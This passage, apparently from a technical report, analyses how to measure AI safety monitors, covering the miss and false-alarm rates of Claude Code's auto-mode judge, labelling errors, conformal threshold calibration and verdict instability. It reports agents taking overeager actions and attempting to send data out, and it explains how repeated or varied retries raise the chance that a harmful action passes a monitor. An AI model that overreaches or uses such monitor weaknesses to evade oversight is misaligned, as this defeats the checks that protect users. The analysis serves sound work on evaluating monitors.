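| Real tool calls by Anthropic employees | 10,000 | 8.5% false alarms | 0.4% false alarms | 0.3% to 0.5% |
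| Real overeager actions | 52 | 6.6% misses | 17% misses | 8% to 30% |
| Synthetic attempts to send data out | 1,000 | 1.8% misses | 5.7% misses | 4% to 7% |

The second stage cleared about 95% of the harmless calls that the first had flagged. It also cleared roughly a tenth of the flagged overeager actions, which accounts for most of the 17%.

Anthropic gives percentages without counts. Nine misses in 52 would round to 17%, but no whole number of misses gives 6.6%, since three would be 5.8% and four would be 7.7%. Anthropic does not explain the figure. It may have averaged several runs over the same 52 actions, in which case the 17% could also be an average. Averaging would not add new cases, so the interval could not be much narrower than the one in the table.

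The interval could be wider, because some of the 52 actions may come from the same session and be correlated. Anthropic took them from employees' sessions but does not give the number of sessions. If, for example, there were 26 sessions with two actions each and a correlation of 0.5 between the two, the 52 actions would give about as much information as 35 independent ones, and the interval would run from roughly 7% to 34%.

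The synthetic test gives a lower and much more precise miss rate than the test on real actions. The two intervals do not overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The synthetic cases all involve data leaving the user's control, whereas the real ones include other kinds of overreach. The real actions also come from an agent that was trying to help, and the judge often mistook something the user had said for consent. The synthetic cases presumably contain fewer such remarks. Pooling the two sets would give a miss rate of about 6% with a narrow interval, but that figure would mostly reflect how many synthetic cases Anthropic chose to generate.

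The false-alarm rate looks like the most solid of the three results because it is based on 10,000 cases, but Anthropic does not explain how it established that the calls were harmless. It also does not say whether they include calls that fixed rules allow before the judge runs. If they do, the judge's false-alarm rate on the calls it examines is higher than 0.4%.

### When harmful actions are rare

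Suppose the judge examines a million actions and one in 10,000 is harmful, a rate chosen for illustration. It blocks 83 of the 100 harmful actions and misses 17. It also blocks about 4,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so only about 2% of the actions it blocks are harmful.

In general, if b is the base rate, r the recall and f the false-alarm rate, the justified share of blocks is br / (br + (1 − b)f). Recall has little effect on this share here. If the true miss rate were 8% or 30%, the judge would miss 8 or 30 cases instead of 17, but the justified share of blocks would stay close to 2%. To make half the blocks justified, the developer would have to lower the false-alarm rate to about one in 12,000. By the rule of three, showing that the judge had achieved this would take about 36,000 harmless cases with no false alarms.

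With only 2% of blocks justified, it would be impractical for a person to review each one, because they would see about 48 harmless actions for every harmful one. Auto mode instead returns the block to the agent with a reason, and the agent usually finds another way to do the task. The software involves the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. A false alarm therefore typically causes one retry, so Anthropic can accept many of them.

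Rarity also makes harmful test cases hard to find. At the same base rate, a random sample would need about three million actions to contain 299 harmful ones. Labelling only the actions the monitor blocked takes less work, but it cannot reveal the miss rate. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, prove this for filters that select documents for human review, and the same argument applies to monitors. The labels on the blocked actions would be identical whether every allowed action was harmless or every one was harmful.

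Auditors therefore have to label a random sample of allowed actions. To show with 95% confidence that at most 30 of the roughly 996,000 allowed actions were harmful, they would need to label about 100,000 and find no harmful ones. If 17 of the allowed actions were harmful, the sample would contain at least one of them about five times in six, and the audit would then fail. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that no valid audit can do fundamentally better if it must work for every pattern of misses. Auditors may sample more heavily where they expect misses, such as among actions the monitor almost blocked, as long as their bound still covers the rest.

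A monitor can pass an audit and still miss a large share of harmful items. If 1% of all items are harmful and the audit shows that missed harmful items make up at most 0.5% of the total, the monitor may be missing half of the harmful ones.

### Wrong labels

The binomial interval does not account for labelling errors. If users had in fact authorised three of the nine overeager actions that the auto mode judge missed, its miss rate would be 6 of 49, or 12%. Errors of this size are plausible because people can reasonably disagree about what a request like "clean up the PR" permits.

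Labelling is expensive, and developers often give the job to another model. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examines security rules in the instruction files that programmers write for coding agents. A classifier estimated that the agent's built-in controls could cover 16.6% of these rules, well above the share that human labels supported. The classifier repeatedly counted a rule as coverable when it mentioned a command or file path that a control could block, even if the control could not express the rule's full condition.

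If testers know how often the labeller errs, they can correct for it with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. Let θ be the true share of harmful cases. Let s be the labeller's sensitivity, the share of harmful cases that it marks as harmful, and c its specificity, the share of harmless cases that it marks as harmless. As *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out, the share it marks as harmful, a, has two parts:

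a = sθ + (1 − c)(1 − θ)

Solving for the true share gives

θ = (a + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

For example, suppose a labeller with 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity marks 3% of a monitor's allowed actions as harmful. After correcting for the labeller's errors, the harmful share is 0.01 / 0.88, or about 1.1%, so most of the actions the labeller marked were harmless.

Testers have to estimate s and c from cases that people have labelled, which adds uncertainty. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives an interval that accounts for this uncertainty. In one of its examples, an interval narrower than ten percentage points requires about 200 human-labelled cases. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that the correction also becomes unstable when s + c − 1 is small, because the labeller then barely distinguishes harmful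 cases from harmless ones.

The correction is much harder to use when harm is rare. If the labeller above marks 2.1% of actions as harmful, the corrected share is 0.11%. But if its specificity is really 98.1%, the share is 0.23%, and if it is 97.9%, the share is zero. Measuring specificity to within a tenth of a percentage point would take about 75,000 harmless cases with human labels, and testers who can label that many might as well label the actions directly.

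The correction fails if the labeller finds nothing. With a equal to zero, the formula gives zero or a negative number for any labeller that is better than chance. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), an LLM judge reported no defects in a batch of a production agent's work, while human reviewers confirmed 23. Only the human review could show how many defects the judge had missed.

A labeller that resembles the monitor is particularly risky because the two may make the same mistakes. Suppose a monitor blocks 83 of 100 harmful actions, and the labeller recognises 80 of those but only 4 of the 17 that the monitor missed. Testers who trust the labels count 84 harmful actions and 4 misses, so they calculate a miss rate of 4.8% when the true rate is 17%. The labeller's sensitivity is 84% overall but only 24% on the missed actions, so testers should measure it on the actions that the monitor allowed.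 Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari show that if testers can establish that the labeller recognises at least half of the harmful actions of every kind, they can double the upper limit from their audit of allowed actions and keep its guarantee.

### Unrepresentative and reused cases

The interval also doesn't account for differences between the test cases and real use. In an extreme example from Kaur, a system fails only on inputs that the test almost never includes but that make up nearly all of real use, so it can pass the test and still fail nearly every time in use. Kaur also compared two benchmarks of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. Those queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show how much the benchmarks differ from what real attackers write.

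The ordinary traffic in Anthropic's test came from its own employees. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode had become the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan by 12 November 2026. Many users on these plans probably phrase requests differently from Anthropic's engineers and work on different kinds of project. The interval of 0.3% to 0.5% does not account for these differences.

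Another weakness of the 52 overeager actions is that Anthropic also used them to build the judge. It tuned the first stage on them and used them to compare designs, including whether the judge should read the agent's own messages. A designer who keeps the version with the best score will tend to choose one that was lucky on those cases. Suppose five versions each have a true miss rate of 20% and err independently. The version that scores best on 52 cases will, on average, appear to miss only about 14%. Versions of the same judge make many of the same errors, so the effect here is probably smaller, but it still makes the measured miss rate of 17% more likely to be too low than too high.

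Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari therefore require developers to fix the monitor before anyone looks at the labels used to certify it. If the monitor fails and the developer improves it in response, those labels become design data. Testing the next version then requires new labels or a statistical plan that allowed for repeated looks from the start. When real cases are scarce, keeping the test data separate leaves more uncertainty about the miss rate. If Anthropic had tuned on half of its 52 actions and tested on the rest, 4 misses in 26 would have given an interval of 4% to 35%. Choosing a blocking threshold on labelled cases is also tuning, so a limit calculated from the same cases is valid only if the method accounts for that choice.

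## What calibrating a monitor's threshold guarantees

Many model-based monitors give each action or text a score, such as a 0.8 probability of harm, and block whatever scores above a threshold. "Calibration" can refer to the score or to the threshold. A calibrated score matches real frequencies, so about 80% of the actions that score 0.8 are harmful. A calibrated threshold keeps an error rate below a target, such as missing 1% of harmful actions. Scores are often badly wrong as probabilities, but a developer can still calibrate the threshold.

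### Scores as probabilities

Testers usually measure score calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort a monitor's verdicts into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of verdicts in bin b and N is the total. Suppose a monitor assigns 95% confidence to 600 verdicts, of which 85% are right, and 70% confidence to another 400, of which 65% are right. Its ECE is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5, or 8 percentage points.

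*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang et al., 2024) measured the calibration of nine guard models, which are language models trained to classify prompts or replies as safe or unsafe. The models tended to be overconfident. The lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) was 14.4% on prompts and 11.4% on replies. Some models classified well but were poorly calibrated. For example, on prompts that used jailbreaks (tricks for getting round a model's safety training), WildGuard had an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 92.8% but an ECE of 34.9%.

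Newer guards are better calibrated, but a strong classifier can still have unreliable confidence scores. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), the lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) was 8.75%. Qwen3Guard, one of the strongest classifiers, had less reliable confidence and made more errors with over 90% confidence. A developer therefore can't assume that a score of 0.99 means a 1% chance of error.

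### Why a threshold needs only the ranking

Setting a threshold from labelled cases uses only the order of the scores. If a monitor's scores are all ten times too small, the threshold will be ten times smaller too, and every verdict will stay the same. Scores can rank cases well and still be poorly calibrated. *CorrectGuard* (2026) evaluated models that predict whether a guardrail's verdict is correct. On unfamiliar datasets they ranked verdicts well, but even the best had an expected calibration error (ECE) of about 21 percentage points.

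The ranking needs to be fine enough to leave room for adjusting the threshold. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) tested a guard that reasons before it answers and found that 99.8% of its scores were at zero or one, which leaves almost no such room. When the false-alarm rate was held at 1%, the guard kept only about a tenth of its recall. Claude Code's judge answers yes or no, so a developer would first have to extract a score from it, such as the probability the model assigns to "yes".

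### Conformal risk control

*Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) introduced a way to choose a threshold with a guaranteed average error rate for any trained model. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to monitors that check a language model's output as the model produces it.

In this setting, a second model, the verifier, scores the output after each step, which may be a word fragment, a step of reasoning or a whole reply. A high score means the output looks safe. The monitor raises an alarm the first time the score falls below a threshold, λ. Because λ is the same at every step, whether a conversation triggers an alarm depends only on its lowest score. Raising λ produces more alarms and fewer misses.

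To control misses, the developer collects n harmful conversations and counts how many the monitor would miss at each value of λ. Let R be the observed miss rate and α the target. The developer chooses the smallest λ for which

n/(n + 1) × R + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α

If the monitor misses k of the n conversations, the left side equals (k + 1)/(n + 1), which is the miss rate if the monitor were tested on one more harmful conversation and missed it. For a target of 1% with no observed misses, 1/(n + 1) must be at most 0.01, so the developer needs at least 99 harmful conversations. With 98, no threshold satisfies the formula, and the developer falls back to flagging everything. To control false alarms, the developer uses harmless conversations and chooses the largest λ that satisfies the same condition.

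The guarantee assumes that the 99 labelled conversations and the next harmful one in use are exchangeable, meaning that every order of arrival is equally likely. Each conversation's low point is its lowest score. With no misses allowed, λ is set just above the highest low point among the 99, so the monitor misses the new conversation only if its low point is higher than all of theirs. Under exchangeability, the new conversation is no more likely than any of the others to have the highest low point, so the chance of a miss is at most 1 in 100.

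This argument works for a verifier of any quality, but it requires exchangeability and an error rate that never rises as the developer makes the threshold stricter. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that without the second condition the method can fail almost completely. Miss rates meet that condition, but the share of blocks that are unjustified can rise as the threshold gets stricter, so a developer can't use this formula to guarantee precision.

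### One calibration set or the average of many

The 1% is an average over both future cases and the calibration sets the developer might have collected. But the developer collects one set and deploys one threshold, whose true miss rate may be above 1%.

*Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) explains that the true miss rate follows a beta distribution across calibration sets, and that the guarantee fixes only the mean of that distribution. With 99 calibration cases and no misses, the probability that the true miss rate exceeds x is (1 − x)^99 if no scores tie. The true miss rate therefore exceeds 1% for about 37% of calibration sets, 2% for about 14% and 3% for about 5%.

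Angelopoulos and colleagues observed this spread in a medical task, where they aimed to limit the share of tumour pixels that a model missed to 10%. They calibrated on 1,000 images and repeated this for 1,000 random splits of the data. The miss rate averaged 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so many splits probably exceeded 10%.

A stronger version of the method limits how often the true miss rate exceeds α. The developer chooses a confidence level, 1 − δ, and calculates an upper confidence limit on the miss rate at each threshold λ. The smallest λ whose limit is at or below α has a true miss rate of at most α for all but a fraction δ of calibration sets. Schirmer and colleagues use a general-purpose limit, but the exact binomial limit works for simple counts of misses. At 95% confidence and a 1% target, the binomial limit requires at least 299 harmful cases, even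 if the monitor misses none.

| Harmful cases | Misses allowed for a 1% average | Chance that the true rate is then above 1% | Misses allowed for 1% at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 0 | 37% | Too few cases |
| 299 | 2 | 42% | 0 |
| 999 | 9 | 46% | 4 |

With the average version, adding calibration cases does not make the true miss rate less likely to exceed 1%, because the formula permits more misses as the number of cases grows. It does reduce how far above 1% the rate is likely to be. With 999 cases, only one calibration set in twenty gives a true rate above about 1.6%.

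Developers can use the same cases to choose the threshold and to calculate the limit, even though this is a form of tuning. The choice goes wrong only if λ is below the point where the true miss rate reaches 1%. This requires the limit calculated at that one point to be below the true miss rate, which happens with at most 5% of calibration sets. Trying many thresholds adds no risk because they are ordered from lax to strict. Prompts and models have no such order, so a developer who also chooses between those needs separate data.

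Anthropic's 52 overreaching actions would be too few to guarantee a 1% miss rate by either method. Even if the monitor caught all 52 at the chosen threshold, they could only support a claim that the miss rate is at most 1.9% on average, or at most 5.6% with 95% confidence.

### Valid guarantees for weak monitors

Schirmer and colleagues tested both versions on three datasets. The first contained solutions to maths problems by Claude Haiku 4.5, which got 90% right, and a small Mistral model, which got 26% right. The second contained conversations in which people tried to make a language model misbehave, and its verifier was Llama Guard, a general-purpose guard model. The third, FineHarm, contains single exchanges, and its verifier was a small model trained on the dataset's training examples to detect harm word by word.

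Both versions kept false alarms within their targets on all three. The only method that exceeded its targets in the experiments was a rival based on repeated hypothesis tests, one form of which went over targets of 5% and 10% on the Mistral solutions. Recall varied much more. The purpose-trained verifier caught nearly all the harmful exchanges in FineHarm, but the monitors caught less than 80% of the harmful conversations when they used Llama Guard.

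Those two results differ in the data as well as the verifier, so training may not explain the whole gap. To isolate the verifier's effect, a second experiment used the same Mistral solutions but replaced a verifier trained to check mathematical steps with the Mistral model's own confidence in its words. With a false-alarm target of about 30%, recall fell from over 90% to about 50%, although the guarantee was equally valid for both.

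A monitor can therefore meet a guarantee on false alarms and still catch very little. For example, a monitor that flags 5% of conversations at random meets a 5% false-alarm target but catches only 5% of the harmful ones. A guarantee on misses can likewise allow many false alarms, since flagging 99% of conversations at random meets a 1% miss target. Schirmer and colleagues tested control of misses only on the maths problems, where the miss rate stayed within its target but strict targets brought many false alarms. A developer who guarantees one rate has to report the other as well.

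### Groups and individual cases

The guarantee is also an average over the kinds of harmful action that the monitor encounters. Suppose that 95% of harmful actions are deletions and 5% are data leaks. A monitor that misses 0.2% of the deletions and 16.2% of the leaks (about one in six) still has an overall miss rate of exactly 1%.

Developers can set a target for each kind of harm. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that a monitor can control several risks at once by using the strictest threshold that any of the targets requires. Each kind of harm needs its own labelled cases, at least 99 for an average miss rate of 1%, and the strictest threshold will cause more false alarms for everyone. This works only for the kinds of harm that the developer has defined.

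The guarantee doesn't give the probability that a judge will miss a particular harmful command. If the judge always gives the same verdict on that command, it may miss it every time, even when its overall miss rate is 1%.

### When the cases change

Exchangeability fails if the cases in use come from a different distribution than the calibration cases. If 5% of the harmful actions in use are of a new kind that the monitor always misses, and it misses 1% of the rest, its overall miss rate will be about 6%. An attacker who searches for inputs that the monitor misses is an extreme example of such a shift. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove a limit on how much the miss rate can rise, which depends on the distance between the two distributions, but a developer rarely knows that distance.

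A developer who knows how much more common each kind of input has become can restore the guarantee by giving calibration cases of that kind more weight. In practice, the developer has to estimate the weights. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tried this on four classifiers with a related method, which gives each input a set of plausible labels that should contain the true label 90% of the time. On harmful prompts that another model had paraphrased, the share of sets containing the true label fell from 89% to 17.5% for Llama Guard and from 91.5% to 19% for ShieldGemma.

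These drops reflect more than new wording, because all of Leong's calibration cases were harmless and all the later ones were harmful. The failure of the remedy, reweighting, is more informative. For three of the four classifiers, reweighting recovered at most ten percentage points on any of the three kinds of shift, because the estimated weights were the same for every calibration case. Compressing the classifiers' internal representations before estimating the weights recovered 33 points for Llama Guard and 20.5 for ShieldGemma, but Leong measured this on only one kind of shift.

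Developers may not notice that a guarantee has lapsed, since true labels arrive late or never. Sometimes the lapse shows in the classifier's outputs. In *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026), classifiers applied to a different dataset returned an empty set of plausible labels for at least 96% of inputs, though empty sets should be rare when the guarantee holds. That shift was severe, and a milder one might not produce a visible symptom.

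A threshold can also keep meeting its target after its guarantee no longer applies. *CARE* (2026) moved thresholds for controlling omissions in medical summaries from one dataset to another, and 19 of 20 transfers stayed within the 15% target, while the other reached 15.5%. The thresholds had been well within the target on their original data, which left a margin for the change. A developer can create such a margin by calibrating to a stricter target than the one claimed, but would need new labelled cases to check whether it was large enough.

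### The verification tax

Wang (2026), in *The Verification Tax*, argues that better models are harder to audit. The argument concerns score calibration. Suppose an auditor has m labelled cases and the model's error rate is e. Let L be a limit on how sharply the gap between confidence and accuracy can change from one score to the next. Wang proves that, apart from constants and a logarithmic factor, no method can guarantee to estimate the ECE with a typical error smaller than

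(L × e / m)^(1/3)

This floor falls as errors become rarer, which seems to contradict the argument. The table shows the floor for L = 1 and 10,000 labelled cases, ignoring constants.

| Error rate | Floor, in percentage points | Floor divided by error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 16% | 2.5 | 0.16 |
| 1% | 1.0 | 1 |
| 0.1% | 0.46 | 4.6 |

As the error rate falls, auditing gets harder only if the auditor wants precision in proportion to that rate. This is a reasonable demand, because the auditor learns little about a model that errs once in a thousand cases from an ECE estimate that may be off by half a percentage point. To make the floor as small as the error rate e, the auditor needs about L/e² labels. For L = 1, that is 10,000 labels at an error rate of 1% and a million at 0.1%.

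Threshold guarantees avoid most of this labelling burden because they concern an error rate instead of the ECE. By the rule of three, a 95% upper limit of e on that rate needs about 3/e harmful cases, so the number grows with 1/e instead of 1/e². Auditors of scores can also reduce the burden by choosing which scores to label. Wang proves that the floor then falls to about √(e/m), so the required number of labels grows as 1/e. Scores take little compute to produce, so an auditor with plenty of unlabelled traffic could do this.

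Wang's second result is that verifying calibration requires true labels. Two worlds could have the same inputs, the same model scores and the same judgments from a second model, but different true labels. The scores could then match the true frequencies in one world and be far off in the other. Any method that ignores the true labels would give the same answer in both worlds, so it would be badly wrong in at least one.

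The proof is sound, but it covers the worst case, including situations where the judge's opinions are unrelated to the truth. Wang goes further and says such signals provide "zero information", citing experiments in which models' confidence rarely correlated with the size of their calibration gap. These tests were weak. One found a correlation of −0.50 with a p-value of 0.67, so it could easily have missed a real relationship.

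Judges can help estimate accuracy, a simpler quantity. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, a Qwen 2.5 model answered 73.5% of a set of maths questions correctly. Without labels, one judge estimated 82.2% and another 74.9%. Combining each judge's verdicts with a labelled sample changed the estimates to 75.2% and 75.0%. The second judge was already informative, but nobody could have known which judge to trust without some true labels.

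### Guarantees about predicted behaviour

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that predicts whether an agent is likely to become unsafe. In one example, a household robot must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. The monitor reduces each situation to a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen. It counts how often each combination of facts follows another in recorded runs. It then calculates the probability that the robot will stay safe, given its current state, and intervenes if that probability falls below a threshold.

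The guarantee is "probably approximately correct", meaning that with enough recorded runs, the calculated probability is within a chosen margin of the true one, at a chosen confidence level. This limits the error in a prediction, but not misses or false alarms.

It also assumes that the future depends only on the present combination of recorded facts. Suppose the robot is in the kitchen with the stove on in two runs, and in one of them the user has just asked it to fetch a parcel from the porch. Unless the request is among the recorded facts, the monitor calculates the same risk for both runs. Recording more runs would not correct this error, and Wang, Poskitt and colleagues state that their bounds do not cover it.

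For a margin of 10 percentage points at 95% confidence, the calculated requirement is between 530 and about 100,000 recorded runs for each household task, and between 185 and 1,016 for each driving scenario, where the guarantee is narrower. The experiments used 30, so the guarantee does not apply to the monitors tested. In the household tests, the strictest setting cut unsafe outcomes from 40.6% to 2.6%, but it also cut task completion from 59.4% to 10.4%. In the driving tests, the monitor raised no false alarms on safe runs when it was set to intervene if the probability of staying safe fell below 30%. With the threshold at 50%, it raised false alarms on three quarters of safe runs, and at 70% it raised them on all safe runs.

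## How often a monitor changes its verdict on the same input

Labelled tests usually run the monitor only once on each case. That is reasonable for a rule check, but an LLM judge may block a command on one run and allow the same command on the next. The flip rate is the probability that two runs on the same input give different verdicts.

### Where the variation comes from

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, after scoring every possible next token. A setting called the temperature controls how it chooses among them. At temperature one, the model draws a token at random according to the scores, and at temperature zero it always takes the highest-scoring one. The scores can shift slightly between runs, so a judge's answers can differ even at temperature zero, which developers often choose expecting identical answers.

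The shifts come from rounding. Computers store these numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions affects the result. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracts 10^20, it gets 0, because rounding wipes out the 0.1. If it subtracts 10^20 from itself before adding 0.1, it gets 0.1. The order changes because servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and the software splits up its sums differently for different batch sizes. The verdict on one user's command can therefore depend on how many other people are sending requests. People often blame parallel processors that finish their additions in an unpredictable order, but *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 study by the company Thinking Machines Lab, found that repeating the same matrix multiplication gives exactly the same result.

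Such small differences change the output only when two tokens have nearly equal scores. This can happen at only one point if a judge answers just "yes" or "no", but at hundreds of points if it reasons first. One different word early in the reasoning can then lead to a different conclusion.

In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) lists two other likely causes, though the study measured only the overall variation. Many large models send each token to a few of their many sub-networks, or "experts", and the choice of expert can depend on the other requests in the batch. Cloud providers also spread requests over different hardware. The model can change too. A developer can ask for a specific version, but providers eventually withdraw old ones, as happened to a Gemini version Ayyagari had planned to test.

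"Batch-invariant" software removes the effect of batch size by doing the sums in the same order every time. In Thinking Machines' test, repeated runs with this software all gave the same answer, but a task took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a version for SGLang, a program for running language models. Developers who run their own models can use this software, but those who call a model on another company's servers need that company to adopt it. The software does not prevent changes caused by new hardware or a new model version.

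### Judges that compare two answers

Most rerun studies concern leaderboards, where a model acting as judge picks the better of two answers. Ayyagari ran four judges ten times each at temperature zero. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 user prompts, the flip rate was 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 4.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet's rate was 9.7% on a second benchmark. The true rates may be higher, because the cloud platform may have returned saved answers to some repeated requests.

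Gemini, the study's main judge, gave the same verdict in all ten runs on 87.5% of the Arena-Hard comparisons. On the other 12.5%, two runs picked at random disagreed about 40% of the time, and half of these comparisons split seven to three or closer.

Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, found much more variation with GPT-4.1 as the judge on a later version of Arena-Hard, again at temperature zero. When Yorke reran the default setup unchanged, 21.2% of the prompts changed between win, tie and loss. One reason is that each outcome combines two five-level verdicts, one for each order of the answers, so it can change in more ways than a monitor's choice between blocking and allowing. Close calls changed more often, with 43.4% of exact ties changing on a rerun, compared with about 5% of prompts where the judge had a strong preference.

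Yorke also varied the format of the judge's answer. Setups in which the judge reasoned before answering changed 17.7% to 21.2% of outcomes on a rerun, compared with 2.0% to 7.0% for setups in which it gave only a label. Reasoning may create more points where runs can diverge, but some of the instructions also differed in other ways. The label-only format was more repeatable but not necessarily more accurate, and it raised the share of ties from 18.5% to 43.5%.

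Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini judge 29 pairs of answers 50 times each at temperature one. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's own majority verdict. This figure is not comparable with Ayyagari's, which measures how often pairs of runs disagree. If one of ten runs differs from the rest, 10% of the verdicts are in the minority, but 20% of the pairs of runs disagree. Yagubyan also shuffled the order of the answers between runs, so some changes reflect a preference for whichever answer came first. At temperature zero, the share of verdicts that differed from the majority fell to 2.8% for one judge and 7.9% for the other.

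These percentages do not apply directly to a monitor. Yagubyan chose pairs of answers that were both good, and leaderboards also contain many near ties. Many of a monitor's cases are clearer, since most commands are plainly harmless. A monitor probably changes its verdict most often on borderline cases, such as whether a vague request authorised a deletion.

### Judges that assess harm

*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) measured how often LLM judges changed their verdicts on a task much closer to monitoring. Each judge read a written safety policy and a record of an agent's actions, then answered "safe" or "unsafe". The researchers ran every case three times at temperature zero. They then reworded the policy, for example by moving an exception to the beginning, and had three people confirm that its meaning hadn't changed.

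| Judge | Flip rate on identical reruns | Additional flips after rewording, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 6.3% | None |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1 (could be chance) |

These flip rates may overstate those in ordinary use, because the team deliberately included many ambiguous cases. More importantly, a low flip rate did not make a judge reliable. Gemini 3 Flash nearly always repeated its verdict, yet harmless rewording affected it more than any other judge. In one case, an agent had correctly refused a clearly illegal request. A judge called the refusal "unsafe" on every rerun, apparently wrongly, but changed its verdict to "safe" when the team moved an irrelevant exception to the start of the policy.

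*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) also studied safety verdicts, but using paraphrases and translations of the same answers instead of identical inputs. The six judges ran at the default temperature, so the results mix the effects of wording with random variation. On paraphrased answers to requests for advice or decisions in areas such as finance, GPT-4o mini's safety verdicts agreed with one another 98.9% of the time. But it called nearly every answer safe, so high agreement would be expected by chance. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, it scored only 0.13.

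A flip rate measured on ordinary traffic can be low even when the monitor often changes its verdict on harmful commands. Suppose 10,000 commands include 100 harmful ones, and two runs of the monitor disagree on 50 of the harmful commands and none of the others. The overall flip rate is 0.5%, but the rate on harmful commands is 50%. A developer therefore needs to measure the flip rate on harmful cases separately.

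Temperature also affects safety decisions. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that the average flip rate in small open models rose from 7.8% at temperature zero to 19.4% at temperature one. These figures give only a rough sense of the effect's size for monitors, because they measure whether models refuse harmful requests, not whether monitors catch them.

### Why average scores barely move

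Two papers from 2026 report that repeated judging makes little difference, but both measured average scores. In *MÖVE*, a benchmark for the German public sector, Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o mini score 200 answers per task ten times for qualities such as factual correctness. The 95% intervals for the average scores were 0.009 to 0.021 wide on a scale from 0 to 1. Scores for the same answer varied two to four times as much between judge models as between runs of one model.

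That study concerned the quality of answers, but *MTMCS-Bench* (Liu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used a judge to assess harm. GPT-5-mini rated from 1 to 5 how safely other models had handled dangerous conversations, and the team ran the scoring three times. The average scores had a standard deviation of at most 0.07 across the three runs, though many individual ratings could still have changed between runs.

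Averages stay stable because changes in opposite directions cancel out. Between Yorke's first two runs, 105 prompts changed outcome, 56 towards one model and 49 towards the other, so the overall score moved by about one point out of 100. Ayyagari's main judge likewise placed the same five models at the top in all ten runs.

Changes in a monitor's verdicts cancel out in the same way. If a monitor with a flip rate of 5% judges 1,000 actions twice, about 50 verdicts will change. But if the changes are independent, the share of actions it blocks will typically change by less than one percentage point.

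Random variation in a monitor's verdicts does little to undermine a measured miss rate. If testers run the monitor once on each case, the exact binomial interval already accounts for this variation, as well as for chance in which cases they drew. The flip rate matters more for claims about a single action, especially one that an agent may attempt several times.

### When an agent tries again

Running each test case once cannot show which of two monitors with the same average miss rate changes its verdict on the same input. Suppose both miss 10% of harmful actions on average. The first monitor reaches its verdict independently each time, so every harmful action has a 10% chance of passing on each try. The probability that it blocks the same action five times in a row is 0.9^5, or 59%, so the action has a 41% chance of passing at least once. The second monitor always allows the same 10% of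 harmful actions and always blocks the rest, so a randomly chosen harmful action still has a 10% chance of passing at least once in five tries.

Real judges probably fall between these extremes. A third monitor might always miss 5% of harmful actions, miss another 10% half the time, and always catch the remaining 85%. Its average miss rate is also 10%, and its flip rate of 5% is similar to those of several judges in the studies above.

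| Monitor | Flip rate on harmful actions | Passes in 1 try | At least once in 2 tries | At least once in 5 tries | At least once in 50 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent verdicts | 18% | 10% | 19% | 41% | 99.5% |
| Some wavering | 5% | 10% | 12.5% | 14.7% | 15% |
| Fixed verdicts | 0% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

A developer can calculate the chance that a harmful action gets through in two tries from just the average miss rate, m, and the flip rate on harmful actions, f. The action passes on the first try with probability m. The first run blocks it and the second allows it with probability f/2, since half of all disagreements occur in that order. The total is m + f/2. For more tries, the chance depends on how the miss rate varies across actions, but for a given average miss rate it is never higher than if the verdicts were independent.

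Limiting the number of tries reduces the risk. If the software involves the user after three blocks in a row, as auto mode does, an action has a 27% chance of getting past the first monitor before then. The developer could also store each verdict and return it whenever the identical input recurs. The first monitor would then behave like the second, and the chance of an action passing within five tries would fall from 41% to 10%.

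However, an agent rarely gives the judge exactly the same input twice. After a block, it often tries a different command, and even a repeated command comes with a longer conversation behind it. The judge may reach a different verdict on this new input even if it always gives the same verdict on identical inputs. The 10% figure is therefore likely to be too optimistic for an agent that keeps varying its approach.

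Retries also help when a judge blocks a harmless action by chance, because the action will probably pass on the next try, but not if the judge always misjudges that action.

### Majority votes

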